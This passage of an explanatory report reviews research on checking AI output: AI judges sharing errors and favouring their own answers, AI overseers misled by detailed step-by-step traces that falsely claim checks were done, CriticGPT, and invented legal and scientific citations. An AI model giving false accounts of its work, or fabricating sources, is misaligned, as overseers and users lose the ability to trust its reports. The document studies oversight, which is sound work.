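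Tests on other people's data give some reassurance. On ExpertQA, a set of AI answers to questions written by experts, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the existing labels on 90 of 200 sentences. The team removed 14 that made no checkable claim and gave 30 of the rest to experts, who saw neither the existing label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict. The experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of the 30.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with paper abstracts, reviewing the 29 disagreements between the detector and the original labels raised the detector's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher estimate is generous. Twelve of the disagreements had labels that the abstract didn't support. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, and they favoured the original label in 6 of those. Reviewing only the disagreements also can't lower the detector's estimated accuracy, because any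 claim that both the detector and the original label got wrong still counts as correct.

### Later tests of people and AI on the same claims

Newer studies, with newer models, fit the idea that finding evidence is harder than judging it. Niwa and colleagues gave two additional annotators 50 claims along with the passages that earlier annotators had relied on. All the labels agreed on 94% of the factual judgments. AI models did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in longer documents or among several sources. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question, where errors do the most harm, than on side details.

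AI judges perform nearly as well as people when they have the evidence in front of them. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared them with two human annotators on claims from AI search tools. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator marked as unsupported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 45. They wrongly flagged between 3 and 5 of the 55 claims that this annotator accepted. GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that the other annotator had accepted, apparently because it judged overstatement more strictly.

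*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used people as auditors from the start. Two AI models labelled 800 claims that reviewers had made about scientific papers, based on the discussion between the reviewers and each paper's authors. A person decided the label where the models disagreed, which was about 40% of the claims. On 300 claims that two people also labelled in full, the resulting labels matched the human consensus 90.3% of the time.

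The discussions provided much of the evidence for judging the claims, because authors usually explain where a reviewer has gone wrong. AI models that saw only passages retrieved from the paper matched the human labels on at most 34% of the claims. Part of the disagreement arises because the labels reflect the authors' comments in the discussions as well as the paper.

GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also struggled with a similar task. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave it whole papers and asked it to spot factual errors in reviewers' comments about them. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper had tested only a model that outsiders couldn't use, when an appendix gave results for a public one. GPT-5.5's AUROC against expert labels was between 0.63 and 0.68 in three fields, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Factual errors made up only 4.8% of the comments on language-technology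 papers and 2.5% of those in the natural sciences, so at any setting that caught a useful share of the errors, most of the comments it flagged would not be errors.

All four of these studies treat human labels as correct, so whenever an AI checker disagrees with a person, the AI is marked wrong. That assumption is doubtful, because specialists working alone in DeepFact were wrong on two out of five claims with known answers. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent mistakes may be the experts' mistakes, and finding out how many would require an audit of the disagreements.

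## AI systems checking other AI systems

The AI auditors in DeepFact gained about as much from another agent's evidence as the specialists did, so a second AI system might be able to replace the human reviewer in checking the first. How well this works depends partly on how many errors the second system misses, but more on whether it misses the same ones as the first.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

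If two AI checkers each miss 10% of factual errors, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 6% when the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed. Testing each checker separately won't reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with 200 errors, the first checker misses 20. The number left after the second check depends on who does it:

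| Second checker | Share of all errors missed | Share missed of the first checker's 20 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system with independent mistakes | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| AI system with similar mistakes | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Person with independent mistakes | 40% | 40% | 8 |

The person is a much less accurate checker than either AI system but still leaves fewer errors than the AI system that repeats the first one's mistakes, so a more accurate AI system can be a poor replacement for a person. A 40% miss rate for the person is realistic, because the specialists in DeepFact missed roughly that share of the planted errors when working alone. Their mistakes were also nearly independent of the agent's.

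### How similar the mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

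This 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the table measures how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Agreement on wrong answers matters for a judge that checks an answer by working out its own, because it passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong. It would pass about 17% of the first model's errors if it chose its wrong answers at random, but 30% with 60% agreement.

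Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as sharing an error. This will happen most often with the most accurate models.

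Simply counting how often two models agree would exaggerate their similarity. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *κ* would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that are right and wrong on exactly the same questions score 1.

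In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the team adjusted for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

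Most of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a somewhat newer panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel, using a formula from survey statistics:

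*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise *n* above 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine AI judges was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with equally accurate but independent judges, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. On another task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was also equivalent to about two independent votes.

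Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the AI panel. That comparison favours people, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The test also deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, but the AI panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

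More recent models may share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, the corresponding figure for Kohli's panel would be about 42%. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but a panel of today's leading models could well be worth more than two votes.

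### What sways an AI overseer

Errors are most strongly correlated when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. They did this in a fresh session, without being told which model had written each answer. The models had consistently higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported a related bias in the newest models, which preferred their own output to better human work on research tasks.

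An overseer's judgment can also depend on how the work is presented. AI agents often hand over an answer with a trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested how traces affect five AI overseers. An assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had listed several requirements, such as good food and a low price. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and each time, one of the review excerpts shown to the overseer revealed the problem. The overseer received anything from no trace to a step-by-step account falsely claiming that the assistant had checked the broken requirement.

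Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the accompanying trace was. But when the excerpts didn't say which restaurant they described, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came without a trace and 60% of those with a detailed one. The rise came mostly from three open models. One Qwen model's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% without a trace to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The Qwen model's stated confidence was about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one, so a person couldn't use its confidence to pick out the false alarms.

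In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's explanation was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt was about. Labelling the excerpts cut the Qwen model's false alarm rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the rate still rose as the trace became more detailed, starting from 25%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that asking for a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes half of the work is wrong. If only 2% is wrong, as in the example of 10,000 claims, the threshold rises to more than 700 times, given the same rates of missed errors and false alarms.

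AI overseers can also be too trusting. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in program code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. Detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points when a note falsely listed a safety check as present. Notes that falsely listed a check as missing did little harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

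In both experiments, the overseer had the evidence needed to reach the right verdict. The restaurant errors were probably easier to catch because a review directly contradicted the recommendation, whereas the overseer had to notice that the safety check was absent. Many factual errors are more like the missing check. If a summary adds an invented detail, the source usually doesn't contradict it, so the overseer has to notice that nothing supports it.

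Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. It worked better to have a model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show the auditor which notes had failed. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could have been chance.

### AI that helps a person check

Another option is to keep the human reviewer and give them an AI assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that pointed out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Current models are far more capable, but the way OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT is still informative.

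To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors ran an existing AI critic on the altered code three times and were told to keep only bugs that it missed at least once. They then compared and rated several critiques of the code, which was easier because they knew of at least one real error that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

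More thorough critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. OpenAI therefore generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose among them by combining the predicted rating with a bonus for length. Changing the bonus shifted the balance between missed bugs and false alarms.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critique covered more of the serious problems than contractors working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT did by itself. They reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT, though more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly improved its precision and had little effect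 on recall.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without the critic, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% appears to cover only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Even so, CriticGPT found real errors that the first person had missed.

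On average, people and AI working together do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23.

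The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team had run the same experiment on different tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
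| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In nearly all of the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Combining people with AI lowered performance when people had to choose among fixed options, as a fact-checker does when labelling a claim right or wrong. It tended to improve performance when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been chance.

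If this pattern holds, giving a person the final decision will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI systems improve. There are exceptions. In DeepFact, the agent was more accurate than the specialists at first, but the specialists were more accurate than the agent once they had seen its evidence. They had reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, and they compared written arguments, which may have helped them overrule it when it was wrong.

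People may also do better if they can learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis. Only 10 included experiments that told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by about the same amount. The estimated gain is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no experiment directly compared people with and without feedback. The lack of feedback is still a concern for human review, because a reviewer who passes a false claim usually never finds out. Planting known errors in the work, as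 Huang and colleagues did with their specialists, would be one way to provide feedback.

### Making the second check different

Software might still be able to replace the human reviewer. If a second AI system misses errors because it makes the same mistakes as the first, a system that makes different mistakes should avoid that problem. The simplest way to try this is to use a model from another developer.

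Some evidence supports this approach. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among several answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Either DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the answers itself, or the choice depends on agreement among models from other developers. Agreement did better on six of seven benchmarks, by 1 to 20 points, and tied on the seventh, but self-judging is a weak baseline.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 56.7%. The improvement may have come only from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song was also unable to verify the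 records of the same-model reviews, so the result needs repeating.

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 300 claims, along with evidence that fact-checkers had collected. Verdicts from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar-sized Gemma model from Google had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two Qwen models of different sizes.

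The team also built a more elaborate procedure in which two AI roles put forward quotations for or against a claim, ordinary code confirmed that each quotation was in the evidence, and an AI auditor judged what it showed. Replacing the Qwen auditor with a Gemma one didn't make the procedure's mistakes any more independent of the Qwen judge's. The largest improvement came from combining the 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which often gave no verdict, with a procedure whose auditor was a smaller Qwen model that gave verdicts more often. This added 10 percentage points but only brought the total to 186 correct verdicts out of 300, which the smaller model had reached by itself. Anyone who wants a second model for its independence should therefore compare the two models' errors on the actual task.

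Checking against a separate source is likely to help more than using a separate model. Two models that read the same article, with the wrong title for a Taylor Swift album, will probably both repeat the mistake, even if different companies built them. A model that reads a different source might catch it, and a database lookup doesn't depend on anything a language model learned in training.

Lookups cover only some claims, but they can still catch more errors than a second AI checker. Suppose a lookup applies to half of all claims and is always right about those. It would leave 10 of the 20 errors that the first checker missed, while a second AI system that makes similar mistakes to the first would leave 12. Using both would leave about 6, if the lookup covers the remaining errors as often as it covers other claims.

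A lookup can only check something narrow, though, such as whether a quotation is genuine, and an AI system may still misread the result. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages said that a different statement had come from a prank website called React 365. Both AI roles quoted that passage as evidence against the vegan claim. The code confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the auditor agreed that it refuted the claim, and the procedure's verdict was "refuted".

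## False citations in court filings and scientific papers

A lookup can settle only narrow questions, such as whether a cited case or paper exists, so false citations should be among the easiest AI errors for software to catch. People should also catch them easily, since anyone with access to the right database can search for the title. Yet lawyers, judges, editors and peer reviewers have all missed some.

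The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in a federal court in Manhattan. According to a later appeals ruling, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a brief in that case cited seven decisions that didn't exist, one of which listed a real judge as a panel member. ChatGPT had made them up, and the Manhattan court sanctioned two lawyers for filing them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI. Most of those decisions involve people who represent themselves.

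### Whether invented cases are becoming rarer

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database behind that count. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, which was 19% fewer than for the first. The fourth quarter was more than half over and he had logged only 117 cases for it, but recent rulings may take time to reach him.

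Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. He also doubts the problem was ever very large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. For comparison, US federal courts had about 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University.

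The database can't show how common false citations are, because it contains only those that courts noticed. Charlotin generally includes a case when a court or tribunal finds or implies that a party relied on invented material, and he doesn't try to track every false citation. A drop in entries could therefore mean either that there are fewer errors or that the errors are harder to spot.

The Princeton team got a less reassuring result when it tested the models directly. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the team gave eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, worked out from real filings that contained false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the team checked in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. About 25% of the citations from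 early GPT-3.5 models were false. This fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Newer models also put more citations into each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify, so a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily mean less checking.

But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the fall in Charlotin's count came in 2026. *NitiBench+*, a November 2026 test of Thai legal knowledge, tested newer models answering from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections of law it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Other current models did far worse. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. Sections of a statute may be easier to remember than court cases, so these rates might not apply to US briefs.

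Charlotin and the Princeton team could both be right. The best models now rarely invent legal sources, at least in this test, while people who use weaker or older models still get invented sources regularly. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have access to a commercial database. They are also the majority in Charlotin's database.

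### Five ways a citation can be wrong

A US case citation names a case and shows where to find the decision. In "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, a series of law reports, and the lawyer is relying on page 767. The parentheses give the court and the year. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types, based on which part of the citation is wrong or whether the lawyer misdescribes the decision.

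Researchers built LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short texts, to test whether software can find such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are AI models' statements of what a case decided. The team checked these by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

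The team's own agent first lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in the text. It marks each one as correct, false or pending, and updates this record after every step. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion, search it for a quotation, or search the web if the database has nothing. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and with GPT-5 it averaged 15.3. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with access to the same database.

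These are the results on the 390 texts set aside for testing:

| Error | What a checker needs | Caught by GPT-5 agent | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A list of cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name belongs to one case and the reference to another | A list of cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quoted words aren't in the opinion | The text of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
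| The case doesn't support the claim | The text, and an understanding of it | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with official page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without the agent's searches, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors, so access to evidence made a large difference.

The GPT-5 agent's weakness was false alarms. Its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong, while Claude Code's precision was 76.1%. The published figures imply roughly 385 false flags from the GPT-5 agent and about 60 from Claude Code, in a test with about 1,000 correct citations. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 37% for the GPT-5 agent and 6% for Claude Code, and lower if some citations received several false flags.

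If the earlier example had 10,000 citations, 200 of them false, the GPT-5 agent would catch about 169 of the false ones and wrongly flag some 3,600 real ones. Claude Code would catch about 126 and wrongly flag about 600. A law firm that is especially worried about missing an error might prefer the GPT-5 agent, but someone would have to check everything it flagged.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database, which lacked about a tenth of the citations in the briefs that the team collected, mostly ones that use a commercial publisher's own numbering. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Code. GPT-5 often kept searching and confirmed 40 of the 132 elsewhere, for example by finding another court document that cited the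 same case.

Page numbers are also an access problem. The official ones come from commercial publishers' editions, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In its blog post, the team reports a much lower figure for GPT-5 on this type of error, 18.2%, and attributes this to the missing page numbers rather than the model. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can check a page reference in a minute. People still have an advantage here only because they can open documents that the software can't, and a commercial publisher could remove that advantage by building a checker on its own database.

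Real errors can be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones, depending on the type. The team created nonexistent cases by citing law reports that don't exist, which makes the 100% less impressive, because AI models usually invent something more plausible. One of the false citations in *Mata*, for instance, pointed to a page where a different case began, so it belongs in the table's second row, where the GPT-5 agent also caught everything. The planted misquotations were unusually subtle because the team changed only a word or two. A sentence that an AI model made up entirely should be easier to catch.

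Real briefs are also much longer than the excerpts. The longest one the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. Even on short texts, the GPT-5 agent used up its 30 steps about 30% of the time, and this accounted for 37% of the errors it missed. Giving the agent more steps would probably help, as would stopping it from repeating failed searches, which it often did.

Liu and colleagues didn't have lawyers check the same texts, so the test can't show whether a person would do better. But people do miss errors of this kind. The agents found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a volume number given as 216 instead of 276.

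### Real cases, false quotations

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief she filed in *Fletcher*. The judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to real court decisions and one to the other side's brief. It also said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when that decision had upheld one.

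Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote for the court that AI errors now often take this form instead of "the more easily recognizable fake cases". She also said the problem had gotten worse, which Charlotin's later counts don't support. But if invented quotations are replacing invented cases, his count could fall only because fewer people notice the errors.

Checking only whether each case existed would probably have missed every misquotation in the *Fletcher* brief. Software with the text of the decisions could still catch the false quotations easily by searching for the exact words. Misstatements of what a court decided are harder to catch because there is no fixed phrase to search for, so the checker has to understand the ruling.

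A Delaware lawyer's attempt to correct a brief made its errors harder to detect. The brief, filed in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, contained invented quotations, which the other side reported to the court. He then filed a corrected version. According to a July 2026 letter from the judge, available from Delaware Courts, he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) adds that he kept insisting that the cases were real and supported his arguments. The cases were real, but with the quotation marks gone, a search for false quotations would miss the fabrication.

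Inexperience with AI doesn't seem to explain the mistake. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a commentator's account of the case (Brinsa, 2026). He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and the errors still reached the court.

### Who has to check

The lawyer who files a document is responsible for its accuracy, whether or not AI helped to write it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to ensure that a filing's factual claims rest on evidence and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. This professional duty is separate from the oversight that laws such as the EU's AI Act require for some AI systems.

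The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the text for accuracy. After public comments, the court decided that the existing rules were enough. Lawyers there must get the law right, but no rule specifically requires a person to do the checking.

The Delaware court was stricter about delegation. The judge wrote that counsel can't meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". A lawyer could presumably still use software to find errors, but couldn't offer its results as proof of having checked.

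Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations too. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal. The court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations. It also refused to award legal fees to the winning side, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a court in Minneapolis wrote that lawyers must complete "a basic cite-check" of the cases their opponents cite.

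Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is a slippery slope. Another objection is that if one side saves an hour by not checking its AI-written brief, the other side may have to spend that hour checking it, and its client will pay. But an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find mistakes, which a tired colleague at the same firm may lack.

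Errors can get through even when several people could check for them. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, a woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter refusing to share the dog with her former partner. His lawyer replied without pointing out that the cases didn't exist, then drafted a proposed court order that cited them as real, and the trial judge adopted the order.

The man appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. In March 2026, the appeals court agreed that this was an error but refused to undo it, because his own lawyer had written the order. Two lawyers and a judge handled the citations, and apparently none of them looked up the cases, perhaps because each assumed that someone else had. An automatic search for the two case names would have been a better safeguard.

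Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could run such a search when or before a document is filed. Court clerks would then deal with the flagged citations and could spend more time helping people without lawyers. Given the false-alarm figures above, a court would need to check each flagged citation before concluding that the case was invented. The team also wants free public access to court opinions with official page numbers. Canada already has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal has remarked that a simple search there is enough to find out whether a case exists. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

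Invented cases can also end up in legal databases, because when a judge writes about a fake case, the citation becomes part of a real decision. Without a warning, a person or an AI agent could take the mention as evidence that the case exists. The risk is greatest for an agent that confirms a citation by finding another document that cites it, as GPT-5 did in the Princeton test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis, one of the main commercial databases, was introducing a notice for decisions that contain unverifiable citations.

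### How many references in papers are invented

Researchers can measure invented references in science more directly than in law, because large public catalogues cover most of the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

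The audit checked only whether a work with the given title exists. Software searched for each title in an index built from the catalogues Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed entries that weren't academic works and corrected titles the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched, and the team searched for those on Google Scholar.

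Many of the references still unmatched after that were probably real. Some had failed to match long before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or because the catalogues didn't include the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched share from before AI models spread as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, without labelling any single reference as invented.

By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

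| Collection | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. An estimate projected from August can't be that exact, but they consider it conservative because their matching tolerated differences in spelling and format. They also found more unmatched references in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the view that AI is the main cause.

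The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which at least half of the references were unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 points. Blocking a small number of obviously fake papers would therefore leave most of the invented references in place. Authors who cited invented works tended to have published less, and papers with more authors had lower rates of invented references, possibly because more people had read the reference list.

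A second audit found far fewer false citations. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes the audit, which was led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University and published as a letter in *The Lancet*. It found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one nonexistent work, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

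*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and his colleagues found 4,046 invented references in total, while Retraction Watch puts the number at 4,406. One of the two sources apparently swapped two digits. Either total covers more than three years, yet is only about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month.

Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, which invented references may lack. They also identified each fabricated reference individually, whereas Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from a statistical excess. The real number is therefore quite uncertain, but both audits found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024.

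### Flags that turn out to be false

Software can find suspicious references with little effort, but it is sometimes wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers about AI were invented. When its author checked the source files of 50 surveys, the figure fell to about 0.14%. Most of the original 17% came from the way the software extracted and classified the references.

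Invented references are so rare that false flags easily outnumber true ones, as in the earlier example of 10,000 claims. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references. The team checked them by hand and confirmed only 30 (6.5%) as invented. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the team counted a reference only if they could verify that details were fabricated.

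People are therefore still useful here, but they don't need to read every reference, because software can pass the great majority and leave the rest for a person to investigate. The author is often the best person to do that, since someone who has read a paper should be able to produce it. Asking authors for a copy of each flagged work would also take reviewers almost no effort.

### What editors and peer reviewers missed

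Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references not found in catalogues with their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. That figure would be too high if some were real works missing from the catalogues, since editors would be right to keep those.

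Moderation caught about 21% of invented references, and journals caught about 15%. If a paper went through both and the same rates applied, about two-thirds of its invented references would remain. The specialists in DeepFact caught over half of the planted errors, although their task was far harder.

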